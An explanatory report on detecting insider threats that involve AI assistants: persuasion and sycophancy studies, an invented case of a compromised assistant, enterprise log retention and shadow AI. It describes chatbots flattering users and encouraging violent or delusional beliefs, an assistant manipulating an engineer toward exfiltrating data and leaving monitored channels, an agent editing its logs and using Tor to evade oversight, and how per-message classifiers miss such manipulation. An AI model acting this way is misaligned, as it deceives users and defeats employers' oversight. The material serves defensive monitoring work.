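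A hostile party could build a more persuasive system than the ones employees normally use. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people. Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions added up to 27%. Both mattered more than tailoring arguments to the individual or using a larger model. An intruder who could only change the instructions of an employer's assistant would be limited to the smaller gain. The same methods made the models less accurate, so an investigator can look for false claims. For example, if an assistant tells an engineer that managers hid a safety report, the employer can find out whether the report exists.

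### Reliance and grievance in everyday conversations

AI assistants sometimes deepen a grievance without being told to. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic, used AI classifiers to rate 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The classifiers rated each conversation for "disempowerment potential", the risk that it would lead users to hold false beliefs, hand their moral judgments to the AI or act against their own values.

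Severe cases were rare. About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) carried a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality, and about one in 300 showed a severely vulnerable user. Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development.

One pattern among the severe cases looks a lot like the validation a recruiter would use. Over 30 to 50 or more exchanges, Claude confirmed users' claims that colleagues, relatives or government agencies were persecuting them. It treated ordinary events, including interactions at work, as evidence, with phrases such as "SMOKING GUN", and the users built on each confirmation. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential received more approval than average, so an employer can't count on staff to report an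 assistant that behaves this way.

For engineers who use an office assistant mainly for code, the low software figure is probably the better guide. When an employee asks the assistant about a feud with a manager, the exchange is closer to the study's personal conversations. The study doesn't show how many such users go on to harm anyone. Its first filter removed conversations in which the user showed malicious intent, and Sharma and colleagues judged each conversation separately instead of following people over weeks.

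Relying on an AI assistant may also lead employees to talk less with other people, who might catch its bad advice. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports experiments that compared a neutral version of GPT-4o with a sycophantic one, meaning one that flatters and agrees too readily. If the effect in the title also occurs at work, an employee who relies on the assistant will be less inclined to ask a colleague who would find its advice strange. Cleared staff may be more exposed to this than most people because security rules discourage them from discussing their work and its strain with friends and family.

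### Transcripts from users who developed delusions

The most detailed evidence about long conversations comes from users who reported that they were psychologically harmed by them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) analyzed 391,562 messages from 19 such users, many of whom came from a support group. An AI model labeled each message using the three preceding messages as context, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

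The chatbots flattered or affirmed the user in more than 70% of their messages. In 37.5%, they attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. When either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. Users voiced violent thoughts in 82 messages, and the chatbots sometimes encouraged those thoughts. The paper gives the rate of encouragement as 17% in one place and a third in another. One user came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide and that its employees had to die.

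These transcripts show that a chatbot can help build a hostile and false belief about an organization even when no recruiter is involved. They do not show how often this happens, among cleared staff or anyone else. The users volunteered because something had gone wrong, the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion, and most of the conversations were with GPT-4o, an older model.

A follow-up, *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), replayed 589 stretches of conversation from 18 such users to newer models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 produced delusion-linked replies 15.6% of the time, against 86.2% for the original chatbots, although the researchers had picked those stretches because the original replies were harmful. Longer histories made some behavior worse. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm in users with suicidal thoughts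 rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. An employer that tests an assistant only with short prompts could therefore miss how it treats someone who has confided in it for weeks.

### Six weeks without an alarming message

In an invented case, Maya is an engineer who tests radar parts at a defense contractor. An intruder has altered the company's AI assistant so that it tries to get her test data.

| Week | What happens in the conversation | How it looks alone | What the earlier weeks add |
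|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maya wants help with a note about a test result that her manager left out of a report. The assistant drafts it and adds that this "must be frustrating". | Routine writing help | Nothing yet |
| 2 | She asks how to answer a poor performance review. The assistant calls the review "part of a pattern". | Career advice | The assistant has joined two events that Maya described separately |
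| 3 | She says she may ask a colleague for advice. The assistant suggests talking it through "here first". | Tact | It discourages a second opinion while her use of the assistant is rising |
| 4 | The assistant suggests that she keep her own copies of the test results in case someone blames her. | Common advice in a workplace dispute | Maya had not asked about copying anything |
| 5 | It offers to prepare a summary for "an independent expert". | Technical editing | The data now has a destination outside the company, and the assistant has never mentioned the official reporting channels |
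| 6 | It recommends that she continue on her personal account because the matter is private. | Sensible privacy advice | The conversation leaves the company's log just before a possible handover |

A message-by-message classifier would probably flag none of this. If it scores each message from 0 to 10 and raises an alert at 7, the cutoff for most labels in the delusion study, any number of replies scoring 2 or 3 will pass without an alert. Giving the classifier the three preceding messages helps little, because they will usually come from the same day.

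A classifier trained to recognize manipulation could fail too. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. The researchers counted eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. On public policy topics, 30.3% of replies contained at least one cue when the model was told to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it was given only a hidden goal. Both versions persuaded people better than static information cards did, and the difference in persuasiveness between them was not statistically significant. A filter for these cues would have let through more than 90% of the replies from the model with only a hidden goal.

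Someone who reads all six weeks can ask better questions, such as who introduced each new step and whether the advice led anywhere a neutral adviser would not have gone. In Maya's case, the assistant introduced nearly every step. An honest assistant would probably have mentioned the company's ethics office or an inspector general by week 4. Software could help by summarizing each person's conversations over time. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) presents an interface that marks manipulative tactics for the user and charts them across a whole conversation, but it was tested in a 30-minute study, much shorter than six weeks.

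The employer could also test the assistant directly. Velez and colleagues propose audits that look for changes in how a chatbot answers the same prompts, and *DelusionEval* shows how to replay a real conversation history to another model. An investigator could send Maya's messages to a clean system and compare the replies. If the clean system keeps referring her to the ethics office and the company's assistant keeps referring her outside the company, the problem lies with the assistant. The clean system should use a different developer's model, since a fresh copy of a misaligned model could be misaligned in the same way.

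All this requires a person or software to read six weeks of Maya's complaints about her manager, which is much more intrusive than checking single messages for restricted documents. Reading the assistant's replies first would reduce the intrusion somewhat. An altered assistant might well try to persuade several employees, so similar suggestions about secrecy or personal accounts across many conversations would be a reason to investigate the software before suspecting any employee.

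### Honest advice and unmonitored channels

The strongest evidence in Maya's log has an innocent reading. Her manager may really have hidden a failed test, and a good friend or a lawyer might recommend keeping records, seeking an independent opinion and moving a private dispute off a work system. A program that treats this sequence as recruitment could investigate a whistleblower, even though the 2011 executive order forbids it to look for protected disclosures. The text alone will often not show which reading is right, so an investigator would have to find out whether the missing test result is real and who the "independent expert" is.

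A capable system may also avoid the log or tamper with it. When someone publicly challenged the agent in the AISI test, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. An employer should therefore store conversation logs where the assistant can't change them. The agent also used Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The institute's security team caught the agent by noticing this unusual traffic, before anyone had read what the agent wrote.

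Leaving a monitored channel can also produce evidence. An AI system that starts persuading an employee through the employer's assistant has to tell the employee where to continue the conversation, and the log will contain that message. A malicious companion app on the employee's own phone doesn't need to send such a message, because all of its conversations with the employee already take place outside the employer's logs.

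## Collecting logs from the assistants an employer provides

An employer can collect more from an enterprise assistant than from any other chatbot, because the main providers store both sides of each conversation and offer collection tools with their business plans. The tools differ in how they handle deleted chats and attachments, so an employer can collect a large amount of private material and still lack a file that an investigator needs.

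### From keyboard to archive

Suppose an engineer opens the company's assistant in a browser, attaches a Word file and asks for a summary. She types a complaint about the customer but deletes it before sending. The employer can record the exchange on her computer, in the browser, at the network gateway or on the provider's server.

User activity monitoring on her computer can capture the complaint she deleted as well as the text she sent. Images of the screen show the reply, but they are awkward to search and miss any part of a long reply that she never scrolled to. The employer holds this recording, which stops if she continues the chat on a phone without the software.

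A browser extension can read the prompt and the attachment before the browser encrypts them. To control what employees put into web tools such as ChatGPT and Gemini, Microsoft combines extensions with data-loss prevention software, which checks outgoing material for restricted content. An extension doesn't cover desktop apps or browsers where it isn't installed. It may also save less than it reads. Microsoft saves prompts and replies from other companies' AI apps only if the employer has set a collection policy to capture content, and the employer's compliance system then stores the copy.

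The network gateway, which carries office traffic to the internet, can log when an employee connected to the assistant and how much data she sent. To save the text and any file she sent, it has to decrypt the traffic and interpret each assistant's format, which the provider may change at any time. It can cover every browser and app on the office network, but nothing on a mobile connection. The employer holds these logs, or a security company does if it runs the gateway.

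The provider's server receives the prompt, the reply and the file whichever device she uses, so it has the most complete record of the exchange. It doesn't receive the complaint she deleted. The provider holds the only copy of this record until the employer downloads one, and some of it is soon deleted. OpenAI deletes the audio of a recorded meeting as soon as it has a transcript, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise compliance information for ChatGPT record mode*. Some files in Enterprise workspaces can expire after 48 hours, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*.

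Anthropic also lets an employer's own security server inspect each covered prompt and refuse it before the model processes it. Anthropic's *Compliance API* calls this arrangement "inference hooks". Hooks can keep a restricted document from reaching the model, while the API only retrieves records afterward. However, the API returns more, including complete non-text files.

### What the four makers keep

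Microsoft's compliance software, Purview, stores the metadata of Copilot conversations separately from their text. According to Microsoft, the audit record for each exchange includes the user, the time, the app, message identifiers, and the files Copilot opened, with their sensitivity labels. It also records attempts to get Copilot to break its rules. The text is stored in a hidden folder in the employee's mailbox, which isn't designed for users or administrators to open directly. Compliance staff search it with eDiscovery tools, which companies use to gather evidence for lawsuits and investigations.

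The other three makers keep the text in their own services, and the employer retrieves it from there. OpenAI's Compliance Logs Platform stores data for only 30 days, and OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* advises customers who want to keep it longer to download the logs continuously. Anthropic's *Retrieve and delete chats, files, and projects* describes a program that lists the chats and then fetches the messages and files of each one. Google uses Vault, its archive for administrators and lawyers. Vault could already search and export Gemini conversations before Google (2026) added retention rules and legal holds on June 11. A legal hold suspends deletion because of a lawsuit or investigation. Google's *Retain Gemini app messages with Vault* covers the details.

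| Assistant | How long the text stays | When an employee deletes a chat | Who can obtain the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | As the employer's retention policy sets | The employee no longer sees it, but Microsoft keeps it searchable until the retention period ends | Staff with a content-viewing role; reviewers named in a scanning policy |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Indefinitely by default; OpenAI sets a 90-day minimum for custom limits | OpenAI schedules permanent deletion within 30 days | Holders of credentials that only a workspace owner can create |
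| Claude Enterprise | As the employer's retention policy allows | The text and files go, but Anthropic still lists an empty chat with the time of deletion | Holders of a compliance key; the Primary Owner, through a data export |
| Gemini app | 1 to 36,500 days, or indefinitely | The employee no longer sees it, but Google keeps it if a rule or hold applies | Administrators and legal staff with access to Vault |

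The third column matters most when an insider acts deliberately. An employer that exports Claude chats every night will not get the text of a chat that an employee wrote and deleted the same afternoon, only a record that the chat existed and when it was deleted. More frequent exports narrow this gap, and the volume is manageable. Anthropic allows 600 requests a minute, so an employer whose 10,000 staff each use five chats a day could fetch each day's messages in about an hour and a half, not counting attachments. Inference hooks avoid the problem for covered prompts, because the employer's server receives each prompt as the employee sends it.

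Google's and Microsoft's tools have a different weakness, which is delay. A new Vault rule can take up to 24 hours to apply, and Vault does not keep chats that employees delete in the meantime. An investigator who sets a rule for one suspect should therefore set it at least a day before the suspect learns of the inquiry. Microsoft's Purview can take 16 days to delete messages that an employer has told it to delete after one day, and a legal hold stops the deletion. When an employee leaves, any messages still under a retention policy move to an inactive mailbox, where compliance staff can search them.

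Temporary chats stay out of an employee's history, but the employer may still be able to read them. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, eligible Enterprise customers can retrieve them through the Compliance API for 30 days, even if the workspace has a different retention period. Anthropic keeps "incognito" chats on business plans for 30 days or longer, depending on the employer's policy, and includes them in data exports. An employee who uses one of these modes to ask about a divorce could easily think that nobody at work can read the question.

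A senior administrator title does not always include the right to read conversations. In Purview, even a Global Administrator needs an extra content-viewing permission to see prompts and replies by default, according to permissions that Microsoft published for an earlier version of its AI monitoring page. Someone who grants permissions could presumably obtain that one too, so an employer should log such changes and have someone outside the IT department check them. OpenAI's *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account* states that an administrator role alone does not give access to sensitive compliance functions. In Vault, staff organize each investigation into a "matter", but Google's *Use Vault to search Gemini app* states that a matter does not restrict which data they can search. A lawyer with broad access who opens a matter about one engineer could still search other people's conversations.

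Employees may be relying on out-of-date assurances. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded a revision of OpenAI's Enterprise Privacy page on May 28, 2026. The revision replaced a statement that only users could view their conversations with one that workspace administrators can view, export and delete them. OpenAI's compliance tools predate the revision, so part of the change may only have corrected the wording. If a company claims its email domain, accounts that employees opened with work addresses may also come under its management, and the administrator may gain access to the data in them.

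Some employers keep a second archive of AI conversations but pay it little attention. When a company connects ChatGPT Enterprise to Purview, Microsoft also stores the prompts and replies in the user's mailbox. Different people can read the two copies, and each copy has its own retention settings, so deleting a chat in ChatGPT may leave the mailbox copy intact.

### Assistants for government staff

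Government customers do not always get the same tools as commercial customers. Microsoft's *RM480730* (2025), a product roadmap entry, lists detection of risky AI use as launched for three government clouds, including the Defense Department's. The detection covers prompts with sensitive information or "risky intent". But Microsoft's logging for Copilot Studio, its tool for building custom assistants, excludes customers on FedRAMP, the federal program for approving cloud services. Anthropic's government deployments use a separate Compliance API, according to its *Access the Compliance API*.

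The commercial documentation is therefore an unreliable guide to DHSChat or to GenAI.mil, the Defense Department's AI platform. DHSChat keeps text inside federal networks, which protects it from an outside company but does not determine how long the Department of Homeland Security stores it or which officials can read it. User activity monitoring on a workstation can capture the conversation regardless.

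### Metadata, sealed text or continuous scanning

An employer that collects only metadata has the least to store and protect. Copilot's audit records contain only metadata, and the audit logs Anthropic lets customers export identify chats and projects without giving their titles or content. These records could show that someone had given an assistant a file with a restricted label, much like the uploads at CISA. They would not show a restricted paragraph pasted into the prompt, since pasted text has no file name or label. Metadata still needs protection, because a file name such as "divorce_settlement_draft" can itself be revealing.

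Metadata also expires. *Control 3.1*, an independent guide to auditing Copilot, notes that Microsoft's premium audit plan keeps email and file-sharing records for a year but Copilot records for only 180 days by default. An employer that wants to keep Copilot records for a year has to set its own retention policy, as *Control 3.1* recommends.

With sealed storage, the employer keeps the full text, but nobody opens a person's log without a reason from outside the logs. Storing the text is cheap. If 10,000 employees each have 20 exchanges a working day, at roughly 800 words each, the text comes to about 250 gigabytes a year. Attachments cost more to store. If one exchange in ten includes a one-megabyte file, the files add about 5,000 gigabytes a year.

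The employer has to keep logs long enough for that reason to emerge. In the OpenAI bugging case, the alleged questions to the internal productivity agent began about six weeks before staff found the recorder. By then, a 30-day limit would have deleted the first two weeks of questions. A 90-day limit would have kept them all, but it would also have kept three months of everyone else's conversations.

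In continuous scanning, software checks every conversation and passes some of them to people. Microsoft Purview's Communication Compliance tool lets employers search AI prompts and replies for keywords, sensitive information or content that a trained classifier recognizes. Reviewers see the full text of each match. Microsoft suggests that employers new to AI conversations might review all of them to learn how staff use the tools, but warns that this could exhaust an organization's storage. Curiosity about how staff use AI is a poor reason to read their conversations, and a survey or usage statistics would provide most of that information.

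Purview's Insider Risk Management tool connects AI use to other records. Microsoft describes a "Risky AI usage" policy that detects visits to AI websites and sensitive information in Copilot conversations. It requires a browser extension on employees' devices, and employers can add personnel data on who is about to leave. Two related policies for "risky users" can start scoring someone's activity after a poor performance review or a demotion, or when software detects threatening, harassing or discriminatory language in the person's messages. Nobody has to review that language alert first, so a classifier's mistake could put an employee under closer watch.

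Microsoft hides employees' names from reviewers by default. This protects anonymity fairly well in a list of downloads but poorly in conversations, which often identify the person, as Patrick Yaroch's did. In 2026 Microsoft announced that insider-risk analysts would be able to read AI messages linked to a risk indicator while the employee's name stays hidden. The feature is on by default, according to a copy of the notice in itelio's *Microsoft Purview Insider Risk Management*. An analyst who reads such a message may recognize a colleague without using the controlled procedure for revealing a name.

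Scanning creates the greatest security and disclosure risks, because it exposes private text to more people and produces flags, scores and reviewers' notes in addition to the original text. If an employee later hurts someone, lawyers can ask why the company did nothing about an earlier flag. Lawyers for an employee who was dismissed because of a flag can also request these records.

### The archive as a target

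An archive of candid conversations would be valuable to a thief because it holds unreleased plans and contract drafts alongside details of employees' debts, illnesses and quarrels. A foreign intelligence service could use it both to steal secrets and to choose whom to recruit or blackmail. On Anthropic's service, a customer's Primary Owner can create one key that covers every linked organization, and by default a request with that key lists all users' chats. Anyone who copied a key with permission to read content could retrieve the company's conversations with a short program.

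The people who run the archive are insiders too. Edward Snowden, for example, had worked as a systems administrator. Providers offer some protection. OpenAI logs every authenticated request to its Compliance API, and Anthropic grants permission to delete content separately from permission to read it. This matters because deletion through Anthropic's API is immediate and permanent, so a dishonest administrator could use it to destroy evidence. Few people should hold either permission, and the person who approves opening a log should not also hold the key.

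Courts can also demand the archive. An engineer who sues over her dismissal might ask for her manager's conversations with the assistant, including any requests for help wording a critical review. The company would have to search for them, and lawyers would have to read other people's private remarks to decide what was relevant. *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery* (davidrobbins, 2026), a guide on Microsoft's community blog, describes separate collection methods for prompts, responses, memories and Copilot's shared pages, so answering such a demand takes more work than exporting one folder.

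An employer that is sued may also have to keep conversations it had promised to delete. In 2025 a court ordered OpenAI to preserve temporary and deleted chats that it would otherwise have erased. The order exempted ChatGPT Enterprise, as VentureBeat reported, and the judge described it as temporary. The surest protection against theft and disclosure is not to collect the text. That is a reason to collect metadata instead, and to keep text only briefly where an employer does collect it.

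### How the records mislead

Even a well-protected archive can lead an investigator to the wrong person when employees share a login. If two technicians on a night shift do so, the log records both people's prompts under one account. Microsoft lists the lack of device identity as a limitation of Copilot audit records in its training material, so an investigator would need door records or the shift schedule to tell the technicians apart. Anthropic's activity records include an internet address and browser details, which help only if the technicians used different machines or browsers.

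The stored copy of an attachment may differ from the file the employee sent. Anthropic keeps some Word, PowerPoint and PDF documents only as extracted text under the original file name, so drawings may be missing. The digital fingerprint in the record is that of the extracted text and will not match the original on the company's server. An investigator who relies on fingerprints could therefore wrongly conclude that the employee uploaded a different file. In ChatGPT Enterprise, deleting a chat does not delete a file saved separately, so a document can remain with no record of what the employee wanted done with it.

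Reviewers can easily misread a prompt or reply when they don't see the rest of the conversation. Communication Compliance lists prompts and replies as separate items, and if only one of them matches a rule, the reviewer's list shows only that one. For example, a reply that reads "copy the drawings to a personal drive, then resign" could look incriminating to a reviewer who hasn't seen the prompt, in which a security trainer asked for a fictional case of data theft. The alerts for risky AI use give more context because they show the prompt and reply in a single thread, according to Microsoft's *MC947048*, a copy of a notice to customers. The logs themselves can also be incomplete. Microsoft's training material warns that the audit log does not cover Copilot in Teams when meeting transcripts are off.

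AI agents make it harder to tell who did what, because a single request can lead an agent to search, open files and write messages on the employee's behalf. If an employee asks Copilot to prepare for a budget meeting and it opens a spreadsheet of salaries, the audit record lists that file under the employee's name, even though the employee may not have known it existed. Instructions hidden in a malicious document can also make the assistant open files without the employee's knowledge. Microsoft's audit record has a field for such attacks, and an analyst should check it before questioning the employee.

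Some logs separate the agent's work from the employee's. Anthropic marks each tool Claude used and the result, and Microsoft's audit record names the agent. Elastic, which makes software for analyzing logs, lists separate OpenAI categories for user conversations, custom agents and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The distinction disappears if the employer copies everything into one table with a single column for the user. It can also disappear when an agent pastes text into another assistant through the employee's browser, because the second assistant receives what looks like an ordinary prompt. A keystroke record from the same computer could then show that nobody typed the words, but that alone wouldn't clear the employee, who could have pasted or dictated them.

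## Personal accounts and devices the employer cannot see

An employer's archive holds only the conversations that employees choose to have on the employer's assistant. An engineer who uses that assistant for test reports can ask a different chatbot about her debts or a job abroad, on a phone that the employer doesn't manage. Coverage, the share of relevant conversations that the employer can lawfully record, limits what even the best screening can find.

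### What the employer can see on each device

Coverage depends on both the account and the device. A managed work device runs whatever software the employer installs. An enrolled personal device belongs to the employee, who has let the employer manage part of it, usually a separate area for work email and apps. A private device has no employer software on it. The table shows what is technically possible, but the law may allow less.

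| Account or model | Managed work device | Personal device enrolled for work | Private device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise account | Text, from the provider and often from the device as well | Text, from the provider | Text, from the provider, if the employer allows employees to sign in from such devices |
| Personal account | Text, if monitoring software or a browser extension captures it; otherwise metadata from the network | Usually nothing in the personal area; metadata and sometimes text in the work area | Nothing, or metadata while the device is on the office network |
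| Relative's account | As for a personal account | As for a personal account | As for a personal account, but under someone else's name |
| Model that runs on the device itself | Text, if monitoring software captures the screen or keystrokes; otherwise perhaps a sign that the model is installed | Usually nothing | Nothing |

The provider's copy of an enterprise conversation includes even questions the employee typed at home on her own phone. For everything else in the table, the employer depends on its own software and network.

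User activity monitoring on a work laptop can record personal chatbot sessions as well as work ones. Without it, the employer may have only network records. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) points out that network tools can detect an encrypted connection to an AI service but miss laptops outside the corporate network. Prompts to a model that runs on the computer itself never leave it, so network tools miss them and no provider has a copy.

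Canale and Soulis built a program that looks for AI agents on Windows computers from traces such as connections, settings and installed software. It checks once an hour and never reads content. In their tests, about one scan in three detected an agent that connected only now and then. An employer with a tool like this can learn that someone runs AI software, but not what the person asked it.

A list of known chatbots also leaves out AI features inside other products, such as a summary button in a document reader. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on critical infrastructure, cites these features and personal accounts as reasons organizations lose track of AI use.

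An employee who uses a relative's account is harder to identify. If they use it on a monitored laptop, the recording still shows who was logged in to the device, but on a home computer the employer sees nothing, and the provider's records are in another person's name. In the OpenAI bugging case, for example, prosecutors link one account to the engineer's wife.

Employees use the same devices for work and private life. In a 2026 phone survey by Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, 26% of employees used their own phones for work, down from 36% in 2023, according to osna.fm. Employers allowed private use of a company phone in 93% of cases. As staff switch to company phones, more of their private conversations move to devices that the employer could monitor.

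### How much AI use happens outside approved tools

Shadow AI is the use of AI tools for work without the employer's approval. Some of the best public evidence on it comes from a 2024 survey of about 9,800 employees in Germany by the research institute ZEW and three public bodies. ZEW's *Employees Use AI* reports that only around a third of AI users said their employer had introduced their main AI tool. The other two thirds were not necessarily breaking rules, since an employer may tolerate a tool it never introduced.

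The University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) covers 48,000 people around the world. Of the employees who use AI at work, 70% use free public tools, 42% use tools from their employer and 18% pay for a public tool themselves. Some use more than one kind. 48% admit they have put company information, such as sales or customer data, into a public tool.

Some employees hide their AI use for reasons unrelated to security. Jobs and Skills Australia, a government body, cites two private surveys from 2024 in which 21% and 27% of workers used AI secretly. It also cites a Slack survey in which the most common reasons for hiding AI use were a feeling that it is cheating and a fear of seeming lazy or less competent. An analyst should therefore not treat a hidden chatbot account as a sign of bad intent.

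Employers seem to know less than their staff do about the use of private AI accounts for work. In a survey of 604 German firms, Bitkom found that 29% were sure their employees did not use them, down from 37% in 2024. About four in ten assumed that employees did, according to heise's *Shadow AI in companies is increasing significantly*, but only 8% thought the practice was widespread. Germany's public employment research institute, IAB (2026), treats its employer-reported count of AI use as a lower bound because staff can use AI without the firm's knowledge.

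The available measurements of actual traffic come from companies that sell security products and benefit when employers worry about shadow AI:

- Netskope, which sells software for monitoring cloud traffic, found that the share of workplace AI users on personal accounts fell from 78% to 47% in a year. The share on accounts managed by the employer rose from 25% to 62%.
- Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026) uses data from LayerX, a browser-security company that Akamai bought. About 47% of workplace AI conversations took place under personal identities. Of the rest, 14.4% ran on personal licenses, although the employee had signed in with a work email address. Employers therefore administered only about 45% of the total.
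- Verizon, which sells network and security services, found that 67% of users reached AI services on work devices through non-corporate accounts, according to National Law Review's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026).

Verizon's press release *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) puts employee use of unapproved AI at 45%. But in the passage that the National Law Review quotes from the full report, 45% is the share of employees who regularly use AI on work devices, "authorized or not".

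Vendors' software mostly monitors work devices and networks, so these figures leave out most use on private phones. Netskope found that 9% of AI users switch between personal and managed accounts, which is about one in seven of those with a managed account. Deel, which sells personnel software, reports a Gartner survey of 12,004 people in early 2026 in which 88% of employees with an AI tool from their employer also used a personal one for work. The survey covered different people and relied on self-reports, but use on devices Netskope doesn't monitor could account for part of the gap.

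Enterprise logs can also hold a good deal of private material. *Employees Are Misusing AI tools at Work* (Paterson, 2026) describes an analysis of nearly two million minutes of AI use, in which 45.6% of employees' personal AI activity ran through enterprise tools. Paterson heads Harmonic Security, which sells AI monitoring, and he urges employers to monitor personal accounts too. As support, he writes that 64% of business use takes place on personal accounts. Earlier in the article, however, he gives 64% as the share of employees' time on personal tools that is spent on business, which is a different quantity.

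### Calculating the chance of detection

None of these figures measures coverage directly, because they count all AI use and not just the conversations that matter to an insider-threat program. An employer can still estimate how much coverage affects its chance of noticing a relevant conversation:

**chance of detection = coverage × chance that a recorded conversation is flagged**

If an employer can record 30% of relevant conversations and its software flags 80% of those, it would detect 24% of all relevant conversations (0.30 × 0.80). Perfect software would raise this only to 30%, while doubling coverage to 60% with the same software would raise it to 48%.

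An insider who has several relevant conversations gives the employer more chances to detect them. If each of five conversations had an independent 24% chance of detection, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.76⁵, or about 75%. But someone who asks the first question on a private phone will probably ask the other four there out of habit. If 30% of insiders have all their conversations on monitored systems and the rest have none there, the employer can detect at most 30%, however many questions each insider asks.

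### Why deliberate insiders are harder to cover

A careless employee who pastes a restricted report into a chatbot sees this as ordinary work and uses whichever tool is open. Someone planning to steal the report has a reason to avoid the employer's systems. Federal employees with security clearances also know that their agency may be monitoring them.

Average coverage can hide this difference. Suppose that 90 of every 100 relevant conversations come from careless employees and 10 from deliberate insiders. If coverage is 32% for the careless group and 12% for the deliberate one, the average is 30%. With software that flags 80% of what it receives, the employer would detect about 26% of the careless conversations but fewer than 10% of the deliberate ones.

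Some deliberate insiders are impulsive, or have not yet decided to do anything wrong when they ask their first questions. Even Patrick Yaroch, the FBI counterintelligence supervisor, left his questions about moving abroad on his phone, though he had not asked them anywhere the bureau was monitoring.

Announcing that software will read conversations may lower coverage further. If employees respond by moving a third of the recorded conversations to private phones, coverage falls from 30% to 20% and the chance of detection from 24% to 16%. Even software that flagged 90% of what it received would raise that chance only to 18%. An announcement could still be worthwhile if it deterred some people from leaking, which the formula doesn't count.

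Some evidence suggests that bans push employees to use AI on personal devices. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals, some of whom worked at companies that prohibited generative AI. Three interviewees avoided it on company devices but used it on their own laptops. One wondered whether to use AI secretly or to "risk lower productivity and being slower". People who rely on AI partly because of a disability may have more reason than most to get around a ban, so these interviews can't show how common the practice is.

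In the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey, inappropriate use of AI, such as uploading sensitive company information to public tools, was most common among employees who said their organization had banned generative AI (67%, compared with 33% where there was no policy). The survey doesn't show that bans caused the difference. Organizations may impose bans because staff already misuse AI, and where AI is banned, any use breaks a rule.

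Netskope reports that blocking works very well. The number of AI apps it tracks grew fivefold in a year, to more than 1,600, while the number used by the average organization rose only from six to eight. But Netskope's data doesn't show whether an employee who stops using a blocked app has stopped using AI or has switched to a private phone.

These sources concern bans and blocks. No published study appears to measure how many conversations move to private devices after an employer announces that it will read them. An employer could look for a sudden drop in personal topics on its own assistant after the announcement, but the drop would not show where those conversations went.

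### What the AI provider can see

The company behind a personal assistant receives both sides of the conversation on every device, unless the model runs on the device itself. It can therefore detect things that an employer cannot. OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), described how the company does this in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system flags accounts that may have broken OpenAI's usage policy, and human reviewers then decide whether each account did so and whether to refer it to the police.

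Police and prosecutors can demand conversations from a provider, usually with a warrant or another court order, but such demands don't identify an unknown insider in a workforce. A private employer has no such powers. It can report a suspected crime to the police, who may not pursue it. In many places, the law also bars employers from demanding access to an employee's private account.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

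In February 2026 an attacker killed people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over interactions that suggested possible violent intentions, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026). Staff considered referring the attacker to the police at the time but decided against it. Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the company contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police only after the attack.

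O'Leary said reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning" in the account, which was the company's threshold. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a page by Edelson, a law firm that sues technology companies, cites a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees had reviewed the account. Some of them wanted to alert the police, but the company's leaders decided not to.

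OpenAI had loosened its criteria by the time of the letter, dated February 26. The company no longer requires a user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack before it makes a referral. Mental health and behavioral experts also help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria the company would refer the account to the police. She also disclosed that the attacker had used a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but it discovered this account only after the attacker's name became public.

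In September, British Columbia sued OpenAI in California, alleging that the company had failed to warn the police (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026). An American journalist also revealed some of the attacker's conversations that month. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that ChatGPT had shown the attacker how to get around its safeguards. After the journalist's report, the province's attorney general said she had asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that there is accountability for AI (iNFOnews.ca, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat*, 2026).

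The case for a lower threshold for police referrals is strong when lives are at stake, because a banned user can still act or open another account. But a provider with hundreds of millions of users will also refer people who were writing fiction or venting anger, and a police visit can harm them. Some users may also stop confiding in a chatbot that could have steered them toward help. O'Leary's letter gives no figure for how many harmless users the looser criteria would affect, so it is hard to judge whether OpenAI has set the threshold well.

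### Why providers do not give employers a feed

OpenAI refers cases of possible violence to the police. Most of what an insider-threat program looks for would not qualify. An employee who asks a chatbot to translate a stolen design may not break any usage policy, and the provider cannot know that the design is stolen. Questions about debt, resentment or a job abroad are ordinary uses of the product.

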